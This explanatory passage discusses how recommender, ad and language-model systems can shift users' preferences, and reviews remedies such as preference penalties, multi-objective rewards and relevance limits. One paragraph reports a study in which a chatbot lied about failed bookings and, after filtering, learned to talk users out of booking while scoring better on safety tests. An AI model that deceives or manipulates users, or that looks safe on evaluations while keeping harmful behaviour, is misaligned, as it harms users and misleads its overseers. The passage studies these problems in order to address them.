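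Carroll and colleagues instead added a penalty for moving users away from "safe" preferences, such as their original ones or those they would have developed with random recommendations. With the penalty, the long-horizon system's score, measured by users' original tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21, but its engagement fell by 30% to 5.28, below the short-sighted system's. They warn that the method will also penalise harmless changes, because no list of safe changes is complete.

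With ads, the penalty could even favour the wrong threshold. The nearest equivalent would add the change in clicks with users' new expectations to the change with their old ones. The sum is 0.001 − 0.002, a loss, for the stricter threshold and −0.001 + 0.002, a gain, for the looser one. The penalty treats the old expectations as the right ones, so it discourages the publisher from earning more trust. Using random ads as the benchmark would be worse, because users who saw them would learn to expect very little.

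*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can change people's preferences. Each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Another approach is to reward several outcomes at once. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes training language models with measures of long-term effects on users, as rewards or as limits. The weights are hard to choose. Zhu and colleagues set theirs by hand. When they derived weights from how strongly each signal was linked to users returning, the results were slightly worse than when they rewarded agreement alone.

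Filters can fail in less obvious ways. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a travel-booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

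For an ad system, it may be more practical to let the learner maximise clicks only as long as average relevance doesn't fall. The publisher could check this with ratings of both ads and landing pages that the learner never trained on. This limit would block the looser threshold without requiring an estimate of ∂Y/∂ḡ. It would also block some worthwhile changes, such as one that adds 0.002 clicks per page but lowers relevance by 0.001, even though users' reactions would reduce clicks by only 0.00006 per page.
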